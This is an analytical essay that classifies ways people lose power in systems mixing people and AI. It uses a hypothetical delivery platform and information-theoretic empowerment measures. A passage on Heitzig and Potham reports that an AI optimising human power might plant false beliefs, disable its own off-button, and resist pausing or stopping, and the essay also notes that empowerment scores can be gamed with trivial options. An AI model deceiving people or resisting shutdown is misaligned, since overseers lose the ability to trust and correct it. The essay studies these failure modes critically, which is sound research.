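# Types of disempowerment in systems that combine people and AI

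## What it means to lose power in a system of people and machines

Disempowerment is a loss of control or standing. Social theorists have studied it for decades in connection with work, gender and technology. AI researchers now use the word too, for cases ranging from one person relying on a chatbot's bad advice to humanity losing control over its future. Many of these losses happen in systems where AI components sort, advise, decide or carry messages between people. An ordinary delivery service already has most of the parts of such a system.

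A hypothetical company delivers restaurant meals in a mid-sized city. Customers order through an app. Couriers own their bicycles, count as self-employed and wait for offers on their phones. For each order, an allocation algorithm picks a courier, proposes a fee and a route, and updates a score that affects which offers that courier sees next. The company writes the algorithm's rules, can change them at any time, and can close a courier's account.

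Arrangements like the invented company's are common. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. They describe companies that use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people, and workers who lose their income overnight when an app cuts off their access. An EU law, the Platform Work Directive, provides for the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU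 countries met the deadline*.

In the example, the kitchen, the cyclist, the scoring rules and the software deliver dinner together. This makes the service a *socio-technical system*, in which people, rules and machines jointly produce an outcome that none of them produces alone. It is also a *mixed system*, because at least one component that selects, advises or decides is an AI. The company is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system and can change its rules. An *affected person* is anyone whose situation the system changes, whether or not they use it. This includes couriers, customers and the tenant whose doorway is now where thirty riders wait for offers.

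### Power to, power over and standing

Theorists have long disagreed about what power means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) compares the main rival views. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined power as a capacity to act, drawing on the French and Latin verbs for "to be able".

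Describing the delivery platform requires both *power to* and *power over*. *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes one may want, whether or not one wants them now. A courier who accepts every order still has the power to refuse one, and loses that power if the operator removes the refusal button. *Power over* is the ability to determine what another person does or undergoes. The operator exercises it when it closes a courier's account, even though the courier does nothing in response.

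Philip Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, treats "power over" as a special case of "power to": the power to determine outcomes for someone. Pitkin thought the two concepts were fundamentally different. Brey also distinguishes control from influence, which affects what other people do without determining it, but he accepts that the boundary between them is gradual. A customer's one-star rating is a form of influence, but if a rule closes any account rated below 4.2 stars, a few such ratings become something closer to control, and the customers who give them may not know they have this power.

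*Standing* means that the people making a decision must take someone's interests, testimony and objections into account. Neither kind of power quite covers it. Suppose the app wrongly marks two couriers as late. One can write to a member of staff who has to read the complaint and answer it, while the other gets only an automatic acknowledgement. If neither loses work because of the late mark, they earn the same that month, but the operator has to consider only the first courier's objection when it reviews its records.

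*Disempowerment*, then, is a loss of control or standing, judged against a stated comparison case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person can lose either ability. For example, a courier who can choose her own hours but finds no orders during them can set goals but not achieve them. Under this definition, a person can also lose control without any machine gaining it. If the allocation software breaks every Friday night, the couriers' plans fail even though no person or machine has taken control.

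### Who loses, over what, compared with which case

The statement "the platform disempowers couriers" needs three more details before anyone can check it, and different choices for those details can make it true or false.

A claim that people have lost power needs to specify who lost it and over what. A change to the fee formula that rewards long trips may help couriers with electric bicycles and hurt the rest. Chin and colleagues point out that people hold control at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A courier who lets the app choose her streets may keep full control over when she works and how much she earns. She may also keep choosing her streets but lose control over her hours and earnings.

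Writers most easily forget to state the *comparison case*, the arrangement against which they measure the loss. It can be an earlier arrangement, an available alternative or an ideal. Say our courier used to work for one restaurant, on fixed shifts and a fixed wage. Compared with that job, she has gained freedom over her hours and lost a predictable income. Compared with the same platform if it published its scoring rules and let couriers appeal to a person, she has gained nothing and lost the means to correct a mistake. Compared with a cooperative owned by its couriers, she also lacks a vote on the rules. All three conclusions can be true, so two people who use different comparisons without saying so will argue pointlessly.

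Adam Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, writes the comparison case into a formula. The setting is a person who takes advice from an AI over a long period, and the loss at time *t* is

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{beh}}_t\right].$$

The first term is the value the person could have attained without an adviser, starting in situation $x_0$ with their original wants ($u_0$). The second is the value, measured by those same wants, of the course their behaviour is now on, averaged over the ways the interaction might have gone. If the adviser has helped on balance, the difference can be negative, in which case there is no loss.

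Oberman admits a weakness in this baseline. The formula always compares the person with their original unassisted self, but unassisted skill fades with disuse, so after some years the baseline reflects abilities the person no longer has. Using the person's present unaided ability instead would be worse, because the baseline would fall as the skill faded, and growing helplessness would appear as a shrinking loss. The error in a fixed baseline is at least easy to see. However, a figure for disempowerment over ten years then depends heavily on an assumption about what the person could have done in year ten without the machine, which nobody observes.

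### Losing ground and losing outright

A person can lose power while everything they have stays the same or even improves, because others gain more. This is *relative loss*. *Absolute loss* means that the person can do less than in the comparison case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to a future economy run largely by AI. In the relative version, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, but their share of economic influence shrinks, and general prosperity may hide the change. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

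A relative loss of power can lead to an absolute one. Brey takes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, the mechanical tomato harvester in California. Small farms gained some efficiency from the machine, but large farms gained far more and cut their prices, and the small farms lost out. The same can happen to couriers. Suppose new routing software lets a cyclist complete twelve orders an evening instead of ten, while a moped rider goes from twelve to twenty. The cyclist is faster than before but further behind the moped rider. If the city orders no more meals than before and the algorithm favours speed, she may now receive only seven orders. Her relative loss in speed has become an absolute loss of income, so it matters which quantity a writer is talking about. Where people do not compete for the same thing, falling behind may do no harm. A customer whose dinner arrives as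 quickly as ever has no less to eat when a neighbour's dinner comes sooner.

Groups as well as individuals can lose power, and adding up individual gains and losses can miss what happens to the group. Suppose every meal courier earns a little more this year, but the algorithm can now take seconds to replace a rider who logs off, because it has a large pool of newcomers to choose from. A strike no longer stops deliveries, so the couriers as a group have lost the power to bargain. Conversely, a collective agreement restricts what each courier may accept but makes all of them stronger.

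At the largest scale, humanity as a whole can lose power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people stay numerous and materially comfortable but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that this scale does not settle how influence is distributed among people. A world could therefore score high while a few thousand people held nearly all the influence. A high score for humanity would not reflect the courier's complaint and should not be taken as an answer to it.

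### Three senses, and a basketball coach

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) considered what would happen to people if AI systems acquired great power, and identified three things "disempowerment" could mean. *Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that seem worthwhile. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales was writing about AI, but domination and incapacitation apply equally when a company holds the power.

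The word "illegitimate" matters in that account because someone can have power over others without disempowering them. Bales illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they consent to it, and the coach uses it to build their skills, their careers and their bond with one another. It would therefore be wrong to say that the coach disempowers them. Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998) criticised feminist accounts because they tended to see power either as domination or as empowerment and seldom as both. The coach's authority over the players also increases what they can do.

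Couriers directed by an algorithm are not necessarily worse off. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that one plausible factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests. On that reading, people are dominated when others have the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it. A well-paid courier is a hard case because the operator runs the platform for profit and she benefits as a side effect. Bales rejects the view that there is no domination as long as she benefits. If the operator does not exercise its power *for* her benefit, Bales holds, it dominates her, and that domination has to be weighed against the good it brings. A less strict standard would count far fewer workplaces as dominating.

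People can be disempowered in one of these senses without being disempowered in the others. Domination requires one party to have power over another, but Bales notes that one party can gain "power to" without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich while patients gain years of life. A delivery platform's growing capability is therefore not evidence by itself that couriers have become weaker. People can also be incapacitated without anyone having power over them, as when a delivery company leases every cheap storage room near the centre for its kitchens and independent riders have nowhere to keep their bikes. A world under a single human dictator would not count as disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since a human would still steer it, but nearly everyone in it would live under domination.

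### Changes that are not losses of power

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with an AI assistant, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) limit disempowerment to distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. A change in behaviour is not enough to qualify, because technology alters what people do, usually by design. Deference is not enough either, because adults sometimes choose to hand authority to someone else, and whether that harms them depends on the results. For example, a courier who follows a dispatcher's instructions because the dispatcher knows the traffic has given up nothing she wanted to keep. The definition also excludes the mere loss of a skill. Sharma and colleagues consider people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation to be no less empowered.

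Oberman reaches the opposite conclusion about a very similar case. A driver asks an assistant for directions, finds them reliable and stops checking. A year later the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. Oberman counts this as a loss of power even though the driver's goals have not changed. The disagreement arises because Sharma and colleagues ask whether people still see the world accurately and act on their own values, which they do when satellite navigation works. Oberman asks what the driver could still secure *whatever the adviser said*, even if the directions were bad. A lost skill is harmless as long as nobody needs it, and whether anybody needs it depends on who can withdraw or distort its replacement. A courier who once knew the back streets, for example, now depends on the operator of the navigation service.

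### Seven forms

The seven forms below all fit the definition of disempowerment, but they call for different evidence. In the table, an *AI mediator* is an AI component that a person must use, or in practice does use, to reach information, services or other people. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf without approval of each step.

| Form | Diagnostic question |
|---|---|
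| Being subject to another's unchecked power | Who can worsen this person's situation at will, and what would stop them? |
| Depending on an AI mediator | How much worse off would the person be if the mediator disappeared tomorrow? |
| Having a weaker AI agent than the other side | Would the outcome change if the two sides swapped agents? |
| Unequal access to knowledge | Who can find out how the system reached its result, and who cannot? |
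| Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions | Would the person still think and act this way after seeing how the system had steered them? |
| Holding a role without real control or a real appeal | When this person objects or overrides, does the result change? |
| No longer being needed | What would stop working if these people withdrew their contribution? |

This division is an analytical choice, and one event can show several of the forms. When the operator closes the courier's account without giving reasons and answers her appeal with a form letter, she faces unchecked power, dependence on the app, missing knowledge and an empty right of appeal. Separating the forms is useful mainly because their remedies differ. Publishing the scoring rules, for example, would help with the missing knowledge, but she would still have no other employer.

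Other writers divide the subject differently. Kulveit and colleagues divide it by societal system, into the economy, culture and states, which suits their concern with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. Chin and colleagues divide it by scale, from individuals through coordinated groups to humanity. Brey in effect sorts by type of unfreedom, distinguishing force and coercion from manipulation. A division by societal system would put the courier under "economy" without showing which of the seven questions to ask about her.

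## Measuring a person's influence over what happens next

Oberman's formula values a person's prospects by that person's original wants, so it works only if somebody knows what those wants are. A measure from research on artificial life avoids this requirement. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a general guide to behaviour for an animal or robot without a specific task. They noticed that Othello players do well to have many moves available, that money lets a person do more things, and that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. They advised keeping one's options open, and called the quantity behind this advice *empowerment*. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. The word here means an amount of influence, measured in bits, and not the process of giving someone power.

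### Influence in bits

The measure is based on *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a colleague sees only what happened to an order and tries to guess which button the courier pressed. The more the outcome improves the colleague's guess, the more difference the courier's choice made, and if it doesn't help at all, the choice made none. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

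Empowerment is the largest mutual information that a person's actions could have with the later state of the world:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $A$ is the action (or a sequence of actions), $S'$ is the later state, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ the person could use to choose among the available actions.

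Suppose the courier's app offers four buttons: accept the order, decline it, postpone it by ten minutes, or log off. If each leads reliably to a different state, she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. The company then adds an AI assistant that treats postponing as accepting and logging off as declining, so her four actions lead to only two states and she has 1 bit. If a later version assigns her the order whatever she presses, she has 0 bits, even though the app still shows all four buttons.

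Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that when chance plays no part, the measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it for an agent that can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell on an endless square grid. Within five moves the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some paths and lowers the figure slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. But if the agent cannot perceive the pushable box, the figure stays at 5.93 bits.

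Unreliable actions can reduce empowerment by a larger proportion than their error rate. If the courier has two buttons, accept and decline, and one tap in ten registers as the other button, she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, little more than half of the full bit she would have with reliable buttons. The loss is large because an observer can never be sure that a given outcome is the one she chose. If the failed taps produced a recognisable error message instead, she would have 0.9 bits.

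### What people could do and what they actually do

The maximum in the formula covers everything the person could do, including things she never would. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this *potential* empowerment and contrasts it with *effective* empowerment, the mutual information that someone's actual behaviour produces. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down, but her effective empowerment is high only if she actually takes different trails.

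Whether a loss of influence shows up can depend on whether we measure potential or effective empowerment. The courier who accepts every order has zero effective empowerment, because nobody learns anything from an action that never varies. If the operator removes the decline button, her potential empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58, but her effective empowerment stays at zero. Potential empowerment therefore fits "power to" better. However, it can overstate how much influence a design gives people, because it fully counts a refusal option even when it is buried so deep in a menu that no courier has ever found it.

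Researchers can estimate effective empowerment from observed behaviour, which is why Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, adopted it to train assistants for a cooperative cooking game. But it is a poor measure of influence for people with settled goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that someone who always takes the same steps towards a fixed goal generates no information, even if she succeeds every time.

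Designers want such a measure because an assistant could then help people without guessing their goals. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person boxed in by four heavy blocks that a robot could move. A robot that guessed the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them. If neither candidate was the true goal, the success rate fell to 55%, because the robot sometimes put a block on the spot the person wanted to reach. A robot that increased the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed more steps. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant, which writes code until the programmer has a real decision to make and then stops.

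### When helping one person weakens another

Each of these assistants serves one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* what happens to a *bystander*, who shares the assistant's surroundings but is not the person it serves. One of their examples is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few good meeting rooms. The assistant has no goal of hindering the rest of the team and may not even represent them as people with plans.

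Their definition of bystander disempowerment has a comparison case built in. Let $J_B$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a whole episode with later moments counting slightly less. The loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant, and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander loses empowerment overall. For instance, ten extra actions that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits lower it by 2 bits in total. If everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 1.5 bits,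 the net loss is at least 0.5 bits. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, since it assumes a limit on the offsetting gains and does not derive one. It is useful because it directs attention to how often an assistant takes such actions, since opportunities to harm a bystander do no damage unless the assistant acts on them.

To see how often trained assistants take them, the team built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk towards their own goals, score a point on arrival and receive a new goal. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. In every layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and act on it. Neither assistant received a reward or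 penalty for what happened to the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

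More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. When the empowerment-maximising assistant gained the ability to move any box, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to accidentally get in the bystander's way. The power to freeze people had opposite effects under the two objectives. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user, perhaps because it treated those movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant's calculation of the user's prospects already allowed for bystanders moving at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

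The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The trained assistant is compared with one that acts at random. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box alone because the user never needs that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, so the bystander counts as disempowered, whereas a comparison with an assistant that stood still would show no loss. The layout generator also places boxes around the user, so the user needs help from the start. Although the definition refers to how people actually behave, the estimates assume that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random for the next three steps. The trained assistant's behaviour therefore affects the score only through the positions it has already brought about, and the score ignores its likely response to the bystander's next move.

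A larger limitation is that the simulated bystander follows a fixed route-planning program. It does not learn, complain, book the meeting room a week early, ask the manager to switch the assistant off, or give up and stay at home, as a real person might. Some of these responses would reduce the loss and others would increase it, so the experiment cannot show how long a loss would last among people. It does show that an assistant can weaken a third party even when none of its objectives refer to that party, so checking whether a design helps the user is an incomplete test.

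The obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Somebody has to decide how much of the user's success to give up for the bystander's empowerment, because the measure doesn't determine this.

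### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham start from a different idea of power, the capacity to attain many different goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set out a first version, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised one from a list of axioms. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, they estimate $C_g$, the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. The AI does not need to know which goal she really has. Her individual power is

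$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1,$$

and they suggest $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has 2 bits, as in the courier's first case.

The two measures differ when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a courier can choose between two lotteries. Each assigns her one of two districts by coin toss, and the lotteries share no districts, so there are four in all. The outcome always reveals which lottery she chose, so her empowerment in the 2005 sense is 1 bit. But she has at most a 50% chance of getting any particular district, and the goal-based measure gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. The second result seems closer to how she would describe her control over where she works.

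Heitzig and Potham also account for the mistakes people make when choosing among many options. If a person makes such mistakes, each extra option lowers her chance of getting the one she wants. In one of their models, the best number of options is about $e^{\beta} - 1$, where $\beta$ describes how strongly her choices favour the option she prefers. With $\beta = 2$, that is about six. An assistant that maximised the information-theoretic measure would instead offer as many options as it could.

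To combine several people's power, they use a formula that gives most weight to whoever has least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

When $\xi = 1$ and two people have 2 bits each, $P$ is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the total is the same but $P$ drops to about −0.09. At this setting, if both start with 1 bit, no gain to one can make up for the other losing theirs. With higher values of $\xi$, even gains to a larger group cannot make up for that loss. Disempower-Grid's joint objective added the two people's scores, so it had no such safeguard.

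An AI that pursued this objective would have some attractive habits, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible step and making binding commitments that let people plan. The 2026 paper also lists habits many people would not want. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would lead them into a bad outcome. It would usually disable a button that destroys it. It would usually let people pause it, unless they seemed too likely to use the buttons or its help added too much to their power. As people came to rely on it more, it would become less likely to stop when told.

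Heitzig and Potham derive the results about the buttons in a toy model and offer the one about false beliefs as a hypothesis. They are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power as the formula defines it. This reasoning holds only if the formula captures what matters about power, which a person who presses "pause" to no effect has good reason to doubt.

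### Three people with misleading scores

A deceived person can have a high score, because Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only influence that the agent can perceive. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. This makes sense for a robot choosing its next move, but it means that apparent control can count as real control. Suppose the delivery app replies "your case is under review" when the courier chooses "appeal" and "thank you" when she chooses "accept", and the operator then deletes her choice unread either way. She perceives two different results, so she scores 1 bit of influence even though her choice doesn't affect the process.

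Lies about a person's options cause a different error. Suppose the operator falsely tells couriers that declining three orders will close their accounts. All four buttons still work, so potential empowerment remains at 2 bits. A courier who believes the lie accepts every order, so her effective empowerment falls to zero. It would also be zero if she accepted every order because she liked them all, so neither figure shows whether she is acting out of fear.

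If a courier's "accept" button always declines and her "decline" button always accepts, the outcome still reveals exactly which button she pressed, so she scores a full bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about *goal revelation*, the amount an observer could learn from events about which goal a person was pursuing. In their example, a working interface lets a person attain either of two goals 90% of the time, and a rewired one delivers the other goal instead. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, but with the second interface the person never gets what she wants. The courier lacks knowledge of the swap, and if she discovered it, she could regain control by pressing the opposite button. The goal-based measure handles the swap correctly, because her chance of attaining each goal drops to zero.

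Suppose two platforms treat their couriers identically, and neither ever closes an account without cause. A contract forbids one platform from closing accounts this way, while the other's owner could do it tomorrow but has no wish to. Under Bales's account of domination, the two groups of couriers are in very different positions, but every measure described so far can give them the same score, because each depends on what the powerful party actually does or is likely to do. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham take as an axiom that a person's capability depends only on how probable each course of events is, given the AI's actual behaviour.

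Their 2025 version partly fixes this. It models people as expecting the worst action that the AI has not ruled out, so a binding promise can raise their power by letting them plan more boldly. But the final score still uses the AI's real behaviour, so the promise adds nothing if a courier would do the same things without it. One could instead calculate what she could secure if the owner did his worst. That would show the difference between the platforms, but it would also give a score near zero to anyone whose neighbour could attack them. A sensible worst case has to include whatever would stop the neighbour or the owner, such as courts, contracts and rival employers, and somebody must identify those before calculating the score.

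Worthless options, by contrast, inflate the score. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this from the start. Their companion paper describes a creature in the dark that can produce a flash it can see, which adds to its empowerment even if the flash is useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a person has three steps and four possible goals. One assistant blocks every goal but lets the person flip one of seven meaningless switches, or none, at each step. With eight possibilities per step, the person's empowerment is $3 \times \log_2 8 = 9$ bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person attain any of the four goals with certainty, which gives about 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise empowerment would act like the first. The gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added. A delivery app could raise the score in the same way by removing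 the decline button and offering 512 combinations of ringtone and colour scheme.

Ji and colleagues prove that high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to new tasks if the tasks are spread evenly over everything that could happen. But human wants are far from evenly spread, and when some tasks are more likely than others, a highly empowered position might not help at all.

Goal-based measures avoid giving trivial choices too much weight only if someone keeps trivial goals off the list. Heitzig and Potham's formula treats all goals alike, so being able to choose a blue icon counts as much as being able to pay the rent. Their 2026 axioms also require every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal, which makes it hard to exclude trivial goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising such a score could exploit the choice of goals.

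### Why the seven questions remain

These measures are still useful for detecting change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose checking deployed systems by comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would have achieved them by chance. An operator could do this with ordinary logs if it knew what each person was trying to do. They recommend using the check only for monitoring, because training a system to improve its own score would make the score unreliable.

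Even in simulations without switches or swapped controls, the best situation for the person can depend on the measure used. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 possible situations, and looked for the best situation in each. It was the same under empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. A designer who wants a single number therefore has to choose among several measures.

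Whichever measure the designer picks, the number doesn't show why a person's influence changed. A courier's influence may fall from 2 bits to 1 because the operator removed options, because a rival's assistant took the best orders, or because she no longer knows which buttons work. A rule against removing options would help only in the first case. Standing, meaning whether others have to consider a person's objections, is even harder to express in bits. Two couriers wrongly marked late could have the same score even if the operator has to consider an objection from only one of them.

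## Being subject to another's unchecked power

Two operators with identical records can have different power over their couriers if only one has signed away the right to close accounts without cause. Brey calls a power relation symmetrical when the parties are equally strong and settle their conflicts by persuasion or bargaining. In an *asymmetric power relation*, one party is stronger and can impose its will on the other. Examples are the relations between a courier and the company that writes her fee formula, and between a basketball coach and the players. The asymmetry becomes a form of disempowerment only when the weaker party has no means of checking what the stronger one does.

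### Brey's five kinds of power

According to Brey, one party exercises power over another's behaviour by deliberately getting the other to act as she otherwise would not have. He distinguishes five ways of doing this. In each, an artefact can serve as a *delegate*, which someone sets up in advance to have the desired effect in their absence. For example, instead of having a dispatcher phone a courier to threaten her with a penalty, a company can program the penalty into its allocation software, which then serves as a delegate. Brey gives no AI examples, so the last column of the table applies his definitions to AI.

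| Kind | How one party gets another to act | Brey's artefact | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Threatens a loss | Speed camera | Allocation software that sends fewer offers to couriers who refuse orders |
| Seduction | Promises a reward that is scarce and important | Vending machine in a desert that charges $100 for water | Software that sets each courier's bonus just above her usual week's work, in a town with one platform |
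| Force | Removes the alternatives | Low bridge that keeps out tall vehicles | Face recognition that locks a courier out of the app |
| Manipulation | Hides the act, its purpose or the reason for it | Spyware | Pricing model that learns the lowest fee each courier will accept and offers no more |
| Leadership | Relies on accepted authority or on persuasion | Traffic light | Triage software whose ranking nurses follow because they accept the hospital's authority |

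Many AI components affect people only because someone acts on their output, or is expected to. They resemble a speed camera, which slows cars only because drivers know that the authorities will act on the photograph, whereas a speed bump slows cars by itself. A courier's score, for example, affects the courier's work only once the operator uses it to assign orders.

Brey's definitions depend on intention, which makes some real cases hard to classify. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, describes a London driver who has six seconds to accept each job from the ride-hailing company Uber and fears that refusing too many will bring him fewer offers. If Uber designed its software to have this effect, it is coercing him. If the software ignores refusals and the fear rests on a rumour among drivers, nobody is coercing him, although he behaves the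 same way. A company that spread such a false rumour would be both coercing and manipulating drivers.

Seduction depends on the surroundings as much as on the artefact. When three neighbours offer someone the same money to mow their lawns, Brey sees no exercise of power by the one whose offer is accepted. That neighbour would be exercising power if they were the only employer around. The same bonus software can therefore be an instrument of power in a town with one delivery platform and part of an ordinary bargain in a city with five, so an inspector cannot tell which it is from the code alone.

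Brey's scheme covers how power works but not when it wrongs anyone. He notes that people widely accept limits on their freedom that elected institutions impose or that they agreed to by contract. His definition of exercising power also requires an actual choice to act or hold back. An owner who could halve the couriers' fees tomorrow but has never thought of it exercises no power over them, though the couriers may still have reason to complain.

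### The republican argument

That complaint is the subject of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy named after the Roman republic. Its best-known living defender is Philip Pettit. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his definition of domination, which has three conditions: one party has the capacity to interfere, can do so with impunity and at will, and can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make. The argument applies to an operator and a courier as follows.

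1. The operator can change the courier's options at will.
2. Nothing that she controls, alone or together with others, checks this power.
3. A person is free in her choices only if nobody has unchecked power over them.
4. So the courier is unfree, even if the operator treats her well.

The first premise concerns interference, which for Pettit means a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A passenger who happens to take your favourite seat on the train does not interfere in this sense. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a Delft University of Technology dissertation, lists the ways an operator can interfere: removing an option, making it less attractive, manipulating the person's choice, or withholding the means she needs.

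The second premise fails where people have what Pettit calls "antipower", some control over those who have power over them. They don't have to use it all the time. Maas compares this to a rider who lets a horse gallop freely as long as it goes the right way but could turn it at any moment. A courier who has never appealed a decision may still be treated well because she could appeal.

Philosophers mostly dispute the third premise. On the rival liberal view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Republicans reply with the example of a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, yet few people would call him free. Maas adds the case of a wife who needs her husband's permission to go out. Even if he usually agrees, she cannot make reliable plans, because he may change his mind.

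### Whether possible interference is enough

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics whom Hamilton names, think the liberal view can explain such cases. They measure freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. A slave who has to flatter his master to avoid a beating cannot both keep silent and stay unhurt, so he has lost some freedom before anyone hits him. On this account the loss depends on how likely interference is, so a master who would never interfere, whatever the slave did, takes away almost no freedom.

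The two sides agree about the driver who accepts bad jobs out of fear. They disagree only about people whose superiors are reliably harmless, and this matters less than it seems when judging a system design. Outsiders can rarely tell how likely an operator is to cut fees, and that likelihood can change suddenly if the company is sold or needs to show a profit. They can much more easily inspect the contract and software permissions to see what the operator *could* do. Even someone who rejects the third premise has reason to check this, because it limits how much harm a new owner could do.

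A more damaging objection is that the argument would make too many things count as domination. If being able to interfere is enough, a mugger who walks into a park dominates everyone in it. Maas discusses a reply by the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who holds that a mugger merely exploits an opportunity if his victim can go to the police and get a hearing. He dominates her only if society is arranged so that he can expect to get away with it, for example because the police do not take women seriously. By this test, a hacker who could lock a courier's account does not dominate her if the operator would restore it and the police would pursue him, but the operator does dominate her if its contract lets it lock the account for any reason.

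Maas concludes more broadly that everyone in a digital society lives under the domination of successful innovators, because companies can release new technology before there are rules for it. That may be right as a criticism of how societies regulate technology, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two versions of a delivery app, because it applies to everyone. Maas's earlier paper, *Machine learning and power relations* (2022), is more useful for this. It treats domination as a matter of degree that depends on three things: how much the person depends on the other party, how far that party's power reaches, and how hard that party is to hold to account. Someone who applies for a mortgage at the only bank in town is in a worse position than someone who wants a little spare cash and can choose from several banks.

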